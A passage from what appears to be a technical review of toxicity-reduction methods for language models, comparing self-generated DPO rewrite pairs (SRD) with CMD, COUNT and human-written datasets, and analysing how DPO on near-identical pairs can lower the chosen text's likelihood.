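Generation then continues from the rewrite, so one prompt can produce several pairs. Finally, DPO trains the model on all its pairs.

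Llama 3.2 3B produced a list of five words that trigger a toxicity check: "hate", "lazy", "terrible", "dumb" and "stupid". Given the made-up prompt "Our interns have been here a month, and", the model might write "they are lazy". Because "lazy" is on the list, the model checks the sentence, classifies it as toxic, and rewrites it as "they could use some support to stay motivated". The two versions form a pair, and the model continues the text from the rewritten version. The sentence "it would be lazy to blame them" would also trigger the check, but the model should classify it as non-toxic. "They treat every deadline as a suggestion" is about as unkind as "they are lazy", but it would not be checked because it contains none of the listed words.

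The lists also contain ordinary words such as "not", which is on the lists for Llama 3 8B and Qwen. When a model marks a phrase like "are not capable of being civilized", every word in it is added to the count. This makes the list less selective, but it probably helps the check catch insults that contain no rude words. The number of pairs depends heavily on the length of the list. From 6,000 prompts, Llama 3.2 3B produced 514 pairs with five signal words, 4,621 with 50 and 4,919 with 100. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 words.

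With that setting, 20,000 prompts gave 5,957 pairs for Qwen, 9,230 for Llama 3 8B, 11,770 for Llama 3.2 3B and 19,333 for Llama 3.1 8B. Processing 3,000 prompts took 3 hours with the smallest model and 11 hours with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. At the same speed, the full 20,000 would take Llama 3.1 8B nearly two days.

At most 0.02% of the rewrites scored above 0.5 for toxicity on the Perspective API. When the models instead reasoned step by step about how to respond safely, up to 1.25% of the results scored above 0.5.

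### Can a model recognize its own toxicity?

SRD fails if the model can't distinguish toxic text from benign text, so Zhang and colleagues first tested this on 10,000 ToxiGen statements. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the benign ones. The base version, without instruction tuning, wrongly flagged 53% of the benign ones. They therefore used only instruction-tuned models and acknowledge that SRD may not help models that are worse at detecting toxicity.

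ToxiGen may also be an easy test. Llama 3.2 3B had an AUC of 0.93 on its machine-written statements, but only 0.69 on ImplicitHate, a collection of human-written tweets. Training with SRD raised the model's accuracy on the tweets from 76% to 84%, but its AUC only to 0.71. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from a shift in how readily the model answers yes, rather than from a better ability to tell toxic tweets from non-toxic ones.

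Older models did much worse on a related task. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct to identify the toxic segments in a text, and the models found between 4% and 13% of them. Finding the exact words is harder than answering yes or no about a whole text. SRD needs a model to find exact words only for the signal list, and a model that misses many toxic phrases can still find the most frequent words over 8,000 texts.

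### The same training on three sets of pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared SRD's pairs with the human rewrites in ParaDetox and the ChatGPT rewrites in DetoxLLM's data. They trained each of the four models on each dataset, then had them continue 4,000 ToxiGen prompts. The table gives the toxic ratio, which is the share of continuations that were toxic.

| Model | Untrained | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD pairs |
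|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

Fine-tuning on SRD's pairs gave the lowest toxicity on every model. Llama 3.2 3B produced half as many toxic outputs after training on them as it did after training on either of the other datasets, and the gap was larger for Qwen.

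SRD reduces the number of toxic continuations more than it reduces the toxicity of those that remain. After SRD, the single worst continuation from each model still scored between 90% and 92%, compared with 94% to 97% before. The average of the 50 worst is a less noisy measure than one output out of 4,000, and for three of the models it was still between 77% and 82%. Only Llama 3.2 3B's average fell clearly, from 86% to 67%.

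The comparison between datasets favors SRD because its training prompts and the test prompts both come from ToxiGen, whereas the ParaDetox sentences come from online posts and comments. A model trained on SRD's pairs is therefore tested on the same kind of prompt it was trained on. This alone could explain a good part of the gap.

The learning rates also differ. The table gives them in millionths.

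| Model | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |

For three of the models, training on SRD's pairs used ten times the learning rate of training on ParaDetox. In the earlier experiments with mGPT, toxicity fell steadily as the learning rate rose, so the lower rate could have limited how much ParaDetox reduced toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B also went through SRD's pairs twice, for about 39,000 updates, compared with 7,453 on the DetoxLLM data.

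Using the same learning rate for every dataset wouldn't make the comparison fair either. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and judged the quality of their chat answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap between the best and worst combinations was larger than the entire gain from DPO, and the worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO. Good settings for one preference dataset did not carry over reliably to another. A fair comparison would therefore tune the settings for each dataset separately, with equal effort. Zhang and colleagues say only that datasets of different sizes required different settings.

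The Llama 3 8B results are the best evidence that the learning rate doesn't fully explain SRD's lower toxicity. SRD had the lowest learning rate of the three datasets and fewer pairs than ParaDetox, yet its toxic ratio was 6.5 points below that of the DetoxLLM data and 8.6 below that of ParaDetox. However, SRD still had the advantage of familiar prompts.

### CMD and COUNT

Tang and colleagues observed that toxic prompts lead to toxic continuations, so they designed CMD to clean the prompt first. To build the training data, a small neural network finds the toxic segments in a prompt and a second model replaces them with safe wording. The model to be detoxified then writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt. Perspective scores their toxicity, and the least toxic continuation becomes the positive example, while any others that are toxic become negatives. In training, the model learns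 to do the whole sequence itself, from finding the toxic segments to writing the continuation.

CMD adds a contrastive term to the ordinary loss. If $z$ is the model's internal representation of its output, $z_+$ that of the positive example and $z_i$ that of each candidate (including the positive one), the term is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z, z_+)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(\cos(z, z_i)/\tau)}$$

The contrastive loss pulls the output toward the clean continuation and away from the toxic ones. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, and Tang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so each exponential in the loss stays between about 0.37 and 2.7. The loss therefore can't reward ever greater separation.

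With CMD, Llama 2 7B's toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 29.8% to 4.3%, and from 79% to 6% on the toxic prompts alone. Output perplexity also fell, from 55 to 46, whereas most of the methods covered so far raised it or left it about the same. This is probably because text that follows a cleaned prompt can be harmless and still fit its context. The drawback is that the model continues something other than what the user wrote.

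Tang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on data built by ChatGPT. Its expected maximum toxicity was slightly higher than with data it wrote itself (0.19 against 0.17), but its perplexity was much lower (29 against 46). Text from a stronger model can thus make the output more fluent, which is a reason not to have a model write all of its own training data.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.2 3B trained on data that either CMD or SRD had built from the same 6,000 prompts.

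| Training data | Toxic ratio | Mean of 50 worst | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 84.3% | 5.38 | 35.3% |
| CMD | 14.4% | 73.8% | 5.28 | 36.8% |
| SRD | 11.4% | 70.8% | 5.22 | 38.0% |

SRD did somewhat better than CMD on every measure in the table, though CMD's single worst output was slightly milder. The untrained model's toxic ratio is 26.8% here and 33.7% in the main test, so the two tests must have differed. A three-point gap from one training run each is modest evidence that SRD performs better. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't need CMD's extra network or frequent calls to Perspective.

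The comparison with COUNT is a better test of SRD's pairs, because both methods started from the same ParaDetox sentences. COUNT trained Llama 3.2 3B on the human rewrites, while SRD had the model write its own pairs. With 4,000 other ParaDetox sentences as prompts, the toxic ratio was 9.16% without training, 6.63% with COUNT and 6.38% with SRD. The gap between the two methods is ten outputs, which could easily be chance. SRD's 50 most toxic outputs had a lower average toxicity score than COUNT's (69% against 74%), but COUNT's single most toxic output scored lower than SRD's.

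This comparison reflects more than the data, because the two methods use different losses and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt COUNT from a rewriter to a chat model. Still, when the prompts came from the same source, nearly all of SRD's lead over human pairs disappeared. Llama 3.2 3B trained on SRD's 20,000 ToxiGen prompts reached 7.30% on the same sentences, a fifth below the untrained model. On ToxiGen itself, the reduction was three quarters.

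### Perplexity and general ability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SRD doesn't significantly compromise quality since the average perplexity stays below 5, but their figures are harder to interpret than this conclusion implies.

| Model | Untrained | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.85 | 4.57 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 2.94 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
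| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.43 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.11 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 4.82 |

Perplexity more than doubled for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen, rose slightly for Llama 3 8B, and fell for Llama 3.2 3B. A value below 5 does not guarantee good writing, and one as low as 1.85 suggests repetition. In a published example, Llama 3.1 8B without detoxification training generates nearly the same insulting claim about a group three times in a row.

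Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show why perplexity alone can't separate damage from variety. Their subject is a different kind of language model, but the relation holds for any generated text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp(\text{KL} + H)$$

KL measures how far the text's distribution is from that of the scoring model, and $H$ is the text's entropy, a measure of its variety. An increase in $H$ of 0.88 would be enough to cause the rise from 1.85 to 4.44, a factor of 2.4. If the untrained model was repeating itself, the higher value could be an improvement. Zhang and colleagues don't report Dist-n or any other measure of diversity, which would have helped to explain the rise.

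For Llama 3.1 8B, lasting damage from SRD seems unlikely to be the cause. Training on 1,383 of its own pairs gave a perplexity of 4.43, almost the same as training twice on 19,333. All the trained versions, including those trained on ParaDetox and DetoxLLM pairs, fall between 4.2 and 4.6. If training were steadily degrading the text, more training should have raised perplexity.

Qwen's perplexity, by contrast, rose from 3.75 with a signal list of five words to 5.16 with 50 and 6.05 with 100. Longer lists meant more pairs, and the later runs also used higher learning rates or a second pass through the data. With SRD, Qwen's perplexity was 4.82, well above the roughly 3.5 it had with the other two datasets. SRD's advantage in toxicity over those datasets was by far the largest on Qwen, so the model may have moved further along the tradeoff seen in mGPT, where lower toxicity came with higher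 perplexity.

General knowledge seems intact after SRD. MMLU scores rose for all four models, with the smallest gain for Llama 3.1 8B (47.5% to 47.6%) and the largest for Llama 3.2 3B (35.3% to 39.6%). Qwen rose from 60.5% to 63.2% with SRD but fell to about 58% with either of the other datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on a model's own text protects its abilities because the text introduces no outside information. Other results only partly fit this explanation. ParaDetox pairs raised Llama 3 8B's score, and Wang and colleagues, who trained models on general preference data, found that Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% or 71% on MMLU regardless of where the pairs came from.

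The same comparison also gives a reason to doubt the gains themselves. Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B scored 60%, compared with 47.5% here, and their Qwen scored about ten points higher than the untrained one here. The SRD setup probably lowered the models' scores for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as the format of their answers. Training could then raise the scores without teaching the models anything.

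On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 86% to 85% and Qwen's rose from 85% to 86%. All four scores are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of perhaps 100 or 200 problems. Each change may therefore be a difference of one or two answers.

### Whether a constructive rewrite makes the same claim

Zhang and colleagues also scored the pairs, using 6,000 samples from each source. The last two columns show J calculated from their figures with each of the two possible formulas.

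| Pairs | SIM | STA | FL | J as printed | Plain product | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD, from ToxiGen | 0.785 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.918 |
| ParaDetox, by people | 0.933 | 0.969 | 0.771 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.887 |
| SRD, from ParaDetox | 0.794 | 0.909 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.556 | 0.822 |

(The SIM of 0.933 is far above the 0.77 for human rewrites in the earlier tables, so the scales or samples must differ.)

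The printed J in the bottom row matches neither formula. The row's FL matches the human pairs' FL to four decimal places, which could be a copying error, but correcting FL alone wouldn't resolve the mismatch, because even a perfect FL of 1 would give a product of only 0.72.

This matters because the bottom two rows are the fairest comparison in the table, with both sets of rewrites drawn from ParaDetox. SRD's rewrites beat the human ones on the printed J, 0.769 to 0.697, but clearly lose on the product of the printed scores, 0.556 to 0.697. SRD's high score on ToxiGen doesn't settle which rewrites are better, since much of it comes from FL, which tends to be higher for a chat model's prose than for edited posts.

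SRD's lower SIM is deliberate, according to Zhang and colleagues, who prefer natural full-sentence rewrites to word swaps. But the rewriting prompt asks for more than natural wording. It tells the model to keep the core message while focusing on "growth and potential rather than criticism". Three examples show what this means:

- Students who are lazy and don't want to work become students who "may benefit from additional motivation and support".
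- Someone who is weak and can't handle anything becomes someone who is building resilience.
- An idea that is dumb and won't work becomes one that "might need some refinement".

None of these rewrites makes the same claim as its original. The first original says that the students are unwilling to work, while its rewrite would be true of many hardworking students. The second rewrite adds that the person is making an effort. The third nearly contradicts its original, because an idea that won't work is different from one that will work after some refinement. "That idea won't work" would have removed the insult and kept the criticism.

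*Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (Ziems, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar task, positive reframing, as replacing a negative view with a more positive one without contradicting the original meaning. The rewrite about the students arguably fits this definition, but the one about the idea probably doesn't. Even a successful reframing changes the speaker's point of view, which detoxification doesn't require.

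Readers sometimes prefer a free rewrite to a local edit. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), 31 people compared two rewrites of 60 sentences, both by Qwen2.5 7B. The local edit changed only the harmful words, while the free rewrite could change the whole sentence. The free rewrite won the most votes for 39 sentences and the local edit for 15. The most common reason people gave for choosing the local edit was that the free rewrite had changed too much. In one such case, an accusation of lying and fraud had become a suggestion that there might be a misunderstanding to clear up. Park's prompt asked only for a respectful sentence with the same meaning, so SRD's instruction to avoid criticism would probably produce more rewrites like that.

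Preserving meaning arguably doesn't matter for a general model, because a continuation has no source text to stay faithful to. With ToxiGen's prompts, losing the original claim is often desirable, since many of the claims are false stereotypes. But a constructive rewrite doesn't reliably remove them. Saying that an ethnic group may benefit from additional motivation still implies that its members are lazy, and Perspective is unlikely to flag the wording.

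The rewrites may teach the model a style along with the absence of toxicity. One model writes both halves of each SRD pair, which avoids the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found so harmful, but it writes them under different instructions. The rejected half is a free continuation, and the chosen half follows a prompt to use positive, inclusive language. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that when one fixed generator writes all the chosen texts and another all the rejected ones, style alone can sometimes separate the two almost perfectly. Phrases such as "may benefit from" could similarly distinguish SRD's chosen texts. DPO would then reward the model for sounding encouraging, which might make it less likely to call a bad plan bad. The benchmarks in these experiments wouldn't detect that, since MMLU and GSM8K only measure whether answers are correct.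 Asking the models to review flawed essays or business plans, before and after training, would be a more direct test.

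## Nearly identical pairs: how DPO can make the good text less likely too

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected texts. Log-ratios of −5 for the chosen text and −10 for the rejected one therefore give the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the first worked example, but the chosen text is now only about 1/150 as probable as it was before training. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability that both texts lost has moved to other texts.

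Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen texts. Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both texts toward zero. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen text's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected text's fell throughout. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs whose two texts are similar. Rewrite pairs are therefore a special concern, since the two sentences may differ by a single insult.

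### A one-word edit, token by token

Suppose the chosen text is "That idea is bad because it costs too much" and the rejected text is "That idea is garbage because it costs too much". The log-ratio of each text is a sum over its tokens:

$$h(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For "That", "idea" and "is", both texts have the same token after the same words. Their terms therefore cancel exactly in $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$, as they do in COUNT, and DPO has no direct effect on these tokens.

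At the first difference, "bad" and "garbage" compete for the same position. DPO raises one and lowers the other, as intended.

The problem arises in the words after the edit. "Because" follows "bad" in one text and "garbage" in the other, so its two terms no longer cancel. DPO raises the probability of "because" after "bad" and lowers it after "garbage". But the model represents these two contexts in nearly the same way, so each change affects the probability in both.

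In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a simplified model to work out which push is stronger. In this model, the push on a token equals one minus the token's probability. If "because" has a probability of 0.6 after "bad" in the chosen text and 0.5 after "garbage" in the rejected text, the upward push is 0.4 and the downward push is 0.5, so "because" becomes less likely in both sentences. The same happens to every later word that was already more probable in the chosen text, so a longer shared ending lowers the chosen text's probability more.

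This result depends on the shared ending being more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. That isn't obvious for ParaDetox pairs, because the person who wrote the ending had just written the insult. If "because" were more probable after "garbage", the upward push would be stronger and the chosen text would become more likely.

The general rule doesn't need this assumption. Let $\mathbf{g}_w$ and $\mathbf{g}_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which changes to the weights raise each text's log-probability fastest. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately proportional to

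$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \lVert \mathbf{g}_w \rVert^2 - \mathbf{g}_w \cdot \mathbf{g}_l$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \mathbf{g}_w \cdot \mathbf{g}_l - \lVert \mathbf{g}_l \rVert^2$$

If $\mathbf{g}_w$ has length 1, $\mathbf{g}_l$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6, their dot product is 1.2. The log-probability of the chosen text then changes by −0.2 and that of the rejected text by −2.8. The gap widens by 2.6, which lowers the loss, but both texts become less likely. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected text often has the larger gradient, which makes this outcome more likely.

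### Tests on small edits

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Smaug* that the chosen text's log-probability fell under DPO when the two texts in each pair were only a small edit distance apart, according to Yuan and colleagues' summary.

Yuan and colleagues then varied the shared ending directly. They trained the small version of GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs such as "Positive." and "Negative.". In other versions, both labels ended in "sentiment" or in "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen text became more likely when the label was a single word and less likely with either ending, falling further with the longer one. The theory predicts this order, but the measured gradients did not meet the condition for the chosen text to become less likely, possibly because the approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the pattern better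 than it supports the explanation.

Translation is a closer parallel to detoxification. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) paired machine translations with versions corrected by human editors. Like the ParaDetox workers, these editors rewrote flawed sentences into better ones with the same meaning. The researchers trained with identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the log-ratios, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap.

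In German, both the machine translations and their corrections became less likely, though the corrections stayed close to their starting probability. Berger and colleagues suspect that making the machine translations less likely also lowered the probability of the corrections because the two were so similar. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections alone also moved the two together, making both more likely.

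The German output's xCOMET score still rose from 94.3 to 95.9 with IPO, slightly above the 95.6 from ordinary fine-tuning. A small fall in the chosen text's likelihood can therefore be harmless. The Russian results were different because the starting model often translated its instructions instead of the source sentence, and a loss that only separates two texts is a poor way to teach a model to produce either of them. IPO alone reached only 89.7, compared with 95.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

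### Where the lost probability goes

The harm depends on which texts become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues studied this with one-word answers. They asked three models whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO on a single prompt to make each model prefer one answer to another.

| Model | Preference in training | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
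| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |

In the last row, the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer, which does no harm. In the other rows, some of it moved to words with a different or opposite meaning.

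The explanation lies in the model's output vectors, one for each token. Training on the pair favors tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of that shared meaning. The remaining difference may point in a direction largely unrelated to "No". In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along "No" had a length of 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14.

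Each of these drops is the largest between any two points in training, and some were brief. In OLMo, "Yes" became much more likely within five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no". In Gemma, "No" itself was among the tokens that had gained the most probability by step 100 in all ten runs. A developer who stopped training early could still end up with a model that gives the wrong answer.

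The damage was more serious when Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals over other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a second model ranked them. Training lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Making one refusal less likely had also made other refusals less likely, and answers that complied became more likely.

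However, pairs with little contrast don't always backfire. Many of Wehner and Fritz's toxicity pairs probably had a similar flaw, but training on them still made toxic responses rarer.

### A similarity score, and filtering by it

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). For each text, add up the model's internal vectors at the positions where it predicts the text's tokens. With $\mathbf{s}_w$ and $\mathbf{s}_l$ for the two sums,

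$$\text{CHES} = \mathbf{s}_w \cdot \mathbf{s}_l - \lVert \mathbf{s}_w \rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the gradient rule with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen text will become less likely. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers ranked by GPT-4, by training on five subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. Across all five subsets, the higher the scores, the more the likelihood of the chosen texts fell. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a measure, did not predict these drops.

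The formula helps to explain why. If two texts are identical, $\mathbf{s}_w = \mathbf{s}_l$ and the score is exactly zero. The highest scores go to pairs whose rejected text is much longer, because its sum contains more vectors. Identical texts also have no effect on DPO, since every term cancels. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the similarity behind displacement with an UltraFeedback pair in which both answers are "Female.", but that pair can't cause displacement. Close wording is a risk only if training on the few differences, and on the words after them, makes the chosen text less likely.

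Razin and colleagues adjusted CHES for length so that filtering wouldn't simply select long chosen texts, then trained on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and rose more than when they kept all the pairs and added ordinary training on the chosen text.

The filter discarded nearly all the data, keeping 5% of about 370 pairs, or about 18. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Another drawback is that this filter would probably discard rewrite pairs that differ only in an insult, because near-copies should score relatively high once length no longer affects the score.

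### Changing the loss instead

Other remedies keep the data and change the loss. One adds the ordinary supervised term $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which directly rewards the chosen text. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive instead penalizes any fall below the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

If the chosen text is at least as likely as before training, the last term is zero and this is plain DPO. Otherwise, the rejected text's log-ratio must drop by $1 + \lambda$ units to offset each further one-unit drop in the chosen text's log-ratio.

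DPO-Shift (Yang and colleagues) multiplies the rejected text's log-ratio by a factor $f$ below 1, which weakens the push to lower that text's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected text's probability with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. Lowering the current probability then reduces the loss only up to a point.

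Here is how each loss treats the two cases from the start of this section, with $\beta = 0.1$. (The supervised row leaves out the part of the term that is the same in both cases.)

| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −5 and −10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO + supervised term, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.47 | 7.47 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.49 | 0.51 |
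| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.57 | 0.93 |

All four remedies prefer the first case, but to very different degrees, and each has its price.

The supervised term can dominate training. At the start, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it pushes the chosen text up 20 times as strongly as DPO does, and the ratio grows as DPO's push fades. When Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over a tiny dataset, plain DPO lowered the probability of both texts. Adding the supervised term drove the chosen text's probability toward 100% and moved the model far from its reference. With close pairs, training on the good text can also make the bad one more likely, as happened in translation. In detoxification, trying to protect the rewrite would then make the insult more likely too.

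DPO-Positive kept the same Qwen model much closer to its reference and still made the chosen text more likely. The chosen text also became more likely when Yuan and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train models to summarize forum posts. But even with the penalty, a large enough fall in the rejected text can still offset a fall in the chosen text. With $\lambda = 5$, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen text and −35 for the rejected text again give a loss of 0.47. In a toy test with four possible answers per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive protected the chosen answers but made some of them only slightly more likely, and answers outside the pairs could still become more likely. The right value of $\lambda$ is also hard to guess. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values from 5 to 500.

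DPO-Shift leaves a smaller gap between the two texts than DPO does, so with toxicity pairs it suppresses the insult less. Its weaker downward push also helps the chosen text only if the two texts' gradients point in broadly the same direction, which was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs that Yang and colleagues examined with Llama 3 8B.

With an equal mixture, Bounded-DPO guarantees that the chosen text keeps at least half its original probability, provided that training is on a single pair and lowers the loss at every step. However, the push against the rejected text weakens once that text has become much less likely than it was under the reference model, which might be too soon for an insult that was common to begin with.

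The measured benefits are modest. Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Loss | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO + supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

Bounded-DPO beats plain DPO by one or two points, and DPO-Positive helps only the smaller model. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

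### Does this happen in detoxification?

No published test seems to track the likelihood of the chosen text while DPO trains on toxicity pairs, so applying these results to detoxification is an inference. Lee and colleagues describe DPO as promoting the non-toxic continuation while suppressing the toxic one, but the loss guarantees only that the gap between them widens. The nearest measurement is for a different loss with the same weakness, Klein and Nabi's contrastive perplexity. Training with it made held-out neutral sentences less predictable to the model.

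Some existing methods are more at risk of making the good text less likely than others. COUNT and ORPO, which researchers applied to rewriting models, both include an ordinary loss on the chosen text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* describes a method that keeps the model close to its reference at every token of the non-toxic text. Zhang and colleagues used plain DPO, where the reference model is the only restraint. Their models trained on ParaDetox are probably the most at risk, because ParaDetox's edits are so small. Even so, the perplexity of these models' output was close to that of models trained on the looser DetoxLLM rewrites, so any drop in the likelihood of the chosen text did no obvious damage to fluency.

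Toxicity scores might not reveal this problem. If "bad" and "garbage" have a geometry similar to that of "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer "bad" to "garbage" would cancel out the criticism the two words share and could make "good" more likely. The output would then be less toxic, but it would praise what the original text criticized. Detecting this would require checking the output's meaning or the chosen text's likelihood.

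### Close pairs or distant ones

Building toxicity pairs therefore involves a trade-off. Close pairs give the model little chance to learn a preference for some topic, length or style, but their shared words can make the good text less likely too. Distant pairs avoid much of this problem, but the model also learns every other difference between the texts. Wang and colleagues' safety pairs, with chosen texts by GPT-4o and rejected ones by Llama, are a severe example of this second problem.

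Researchers disagree about which risk is worse, as *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) recommends minimal contrast and has a stronger model revise each rejected answer as little as possible. Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose two answers differ enough. Both can be right, because the first recommendation concerns what the model learns from a pair and the second concerns how the probabilities change during training.

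A compromise is to require a large difference in toxicity but not in anything else. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure for pairs in general that weighs the difference in quality against the distance between the texts, both in edits and in log-probability. For toxicity, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps only pairs whose Perspective scores differ by more than 0.3. That rule would remove pairs of two clean texts, but it doesn't keep the topic or style constant. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that once the contrast is sufficient, the quality of the chosen text matters more, so making the rejected text as toxic as possible is unlikely to help much.

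Another option is to keep the close pairs and apply the contrast only to the words that differ. Yuan and colleagues outline such a loss, which would learn a mask that picks out the significant tokens. In the example, the loss would still contrast "bad" with "garbage", but it would no longer apply to "because it costs too much" in either sentence. DivDetox's token weights are a softer version of the same idea. With one-word edits, a program could find the differing words by comparing the two sentences, but when a rewrite changes the whole sentence, there is no obvious set of words to select.

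Checking for displacement takes almost no extra computation, whichever pairs developers use. DPO already computes the log-probability of both texts at every step, so developers only need to record the chosen text's value as well as the gap between the two.

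## Training on the rewritten text alone

DPO can make the clean text less likely because its loss also lowers the probability of the toxic text. Leaving the toxic text out of the loss removes that risk. Two recent methods do this but still make some use of the contrast. They use a toxic model to help produce clean text, then train the models being detoxified on that text alone, with the ordinary loss.

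### UniDetox: text that a toxic model would be unlikely to write

To make their toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 25,150 hateful statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Their way of generating clean text, contrastive decoding, gives each possible next token $c$ the score

$$s(c) = \log p_{\text{base}}(c \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(c \mid x_{<t})$$

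and the chance of picking $c$ is proportional to $e^{s(c)}$, the ratio of the two probabilities.

Text sampled this way is often incoherent, because a token that both models consider absurd can still have a high ratio. Lu and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability under the original model is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. Here is a made-up case with four possible words after "The clerk is":

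| Next word | Original model | Toxic copy | Ratio | Chance without the cutoff | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 12% | 28% |
| helpful | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 29% | 70% |
| stupid | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1% | 2% |
| purple | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 58% | 0% |

The cutoff removes absurd words, but the text can still make little sense. One published sample repeats a sentence word for word and has Major League Baseball receiving its first female soccer coach.

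Lu and colleagues also explain why training on such text should reduce toxicity. For a whole text $x$, and for small differences between the two models' weights $\theta$,

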